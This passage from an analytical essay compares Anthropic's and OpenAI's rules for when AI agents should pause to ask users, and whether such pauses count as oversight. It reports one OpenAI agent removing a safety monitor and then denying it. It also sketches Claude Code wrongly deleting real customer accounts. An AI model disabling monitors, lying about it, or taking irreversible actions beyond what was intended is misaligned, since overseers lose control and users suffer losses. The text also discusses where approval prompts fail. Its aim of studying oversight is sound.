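| The model has only inferred a preference | Don't let it override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority |

When a request is ambiguous, an assistant can answer several interpretations of it, but an agent can rarely act on more than one. For example, it can't cancel two orders because it is unsure which one the user meant. Stating an assumption or reporting an action helps only if the user can still object or undo the result.

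An assistant that followed the rule about one-time requests would send the shopper's lamp to their sister's home without changing the default address.

When a user's request seems unwise, OpenAI wants the model to help them reconsider, but not to treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide as their decision. For example, if a user asks the model to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the user still decides whether to send it.

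OpenAI's approach to contradictions is less cautious. OpenAI (2025) says that a later instruction replaces an earlier one with the same authority, unless there seems to be a mistake. Under this rule, the traveler who set a limit of $100 a night could get the $140 hotel without being asked about it. Mowshowitz found the order of authority essentially unchanged from the previous edition.

Asking has also been a fairly weak default. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in an earlier edition of the spec. OpenAI defines guidelines as instructions that context can override without the user saying so. A model might therefore take a user's impatience as a reason to stop asking, even before an action worth asking about.

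Both companies leave the decision to the model's judgment and set no threshold like Horvitz's. They differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic describes rewarding the model for pausing, while OpenAI more readily accepts an assumption if the model states it. Mowshowitz criticizes many of OpenAI's new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the model without guidance on hard cases. The example of the changed bank details seems to have an obvious answer, since few people would want the agent to pay without asking. A bill 15% higher than usual would be a harder case.

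Both documents describe what the companies want. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Whether the agent's own stops are oversight

Anthropic argues that these stops count as oversight because of how people supervise agents in practice. Claude Code's typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from almost 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. A question brings the user back when Claude has a reason for doubt, without requiring them to approve every step.

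Anthropic therefore advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. In its view, the important thing is that people can monitor the agent and intervene when necessary. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since mandatory approvals would make its products less convenient. But its point about repeated prompts is reasonable, because approving a prompt without reading it does not protect anyone.

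The main objection is that an agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed. Claude saw nothing wrong with storing Leth's categories in the settings, so it had no reason to ask. We can't tell how many such mistakes an agent makes by counting its questions, because it doesn't ask when it is confident. Anthropic notes that stopping to ask is a form of agency, since Claude chooses to ask for guidance when it could have continued.

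Oversight also has to cover agents that behave badly, which may not ask even if they recognize the problem. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, so a person relying on that agent to raise concerns would not have learned about the removal.

Anthropic says that pausing to ask the user should complement permissions and human monitoring, not replace them. Users can set each kind of action to run automatically, require approval or stay blocked. They can also stop the agent at any time, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*.

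The February study offers some support for this reply. New users let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still monitor the agent but step in only when something needs their attention.

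Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, or because they haven't already corrected Claude at an approval prompt. The study doesn't show how many mistakes they missed. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, while checking a legal or medical answer may take as much expertise as writing it. Claude's questions and users' checks aren't independent safeguards if people check less carefully after answering questions, as they seemed to in the experiment on everyday decisions.

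Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to delete the test accounts from a customer database. If two groups of accounts could be the test accounts, Claude may ask which one to delete. But if it confidently assumes that every account without a purchase is a test account, it won't ask, and it will also delete the accounts of real customers who haven't bought anything. An approval prompt could prevent this if it shows which accounts Claude will delete and the developer reads it. A developer who has turned on automatic approval sees no prompt, and the deletion may finish before they can interrupt it.

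Claude Code lets developers add a program that runs before a tool call and can block it, even if the user's settings already allow the call. A company could use such a program to block any command that deletes more than 100 accounts. The check would work even if Claude had no doubts and nobody was watching, but someone would have to think of mass deletions in advance.
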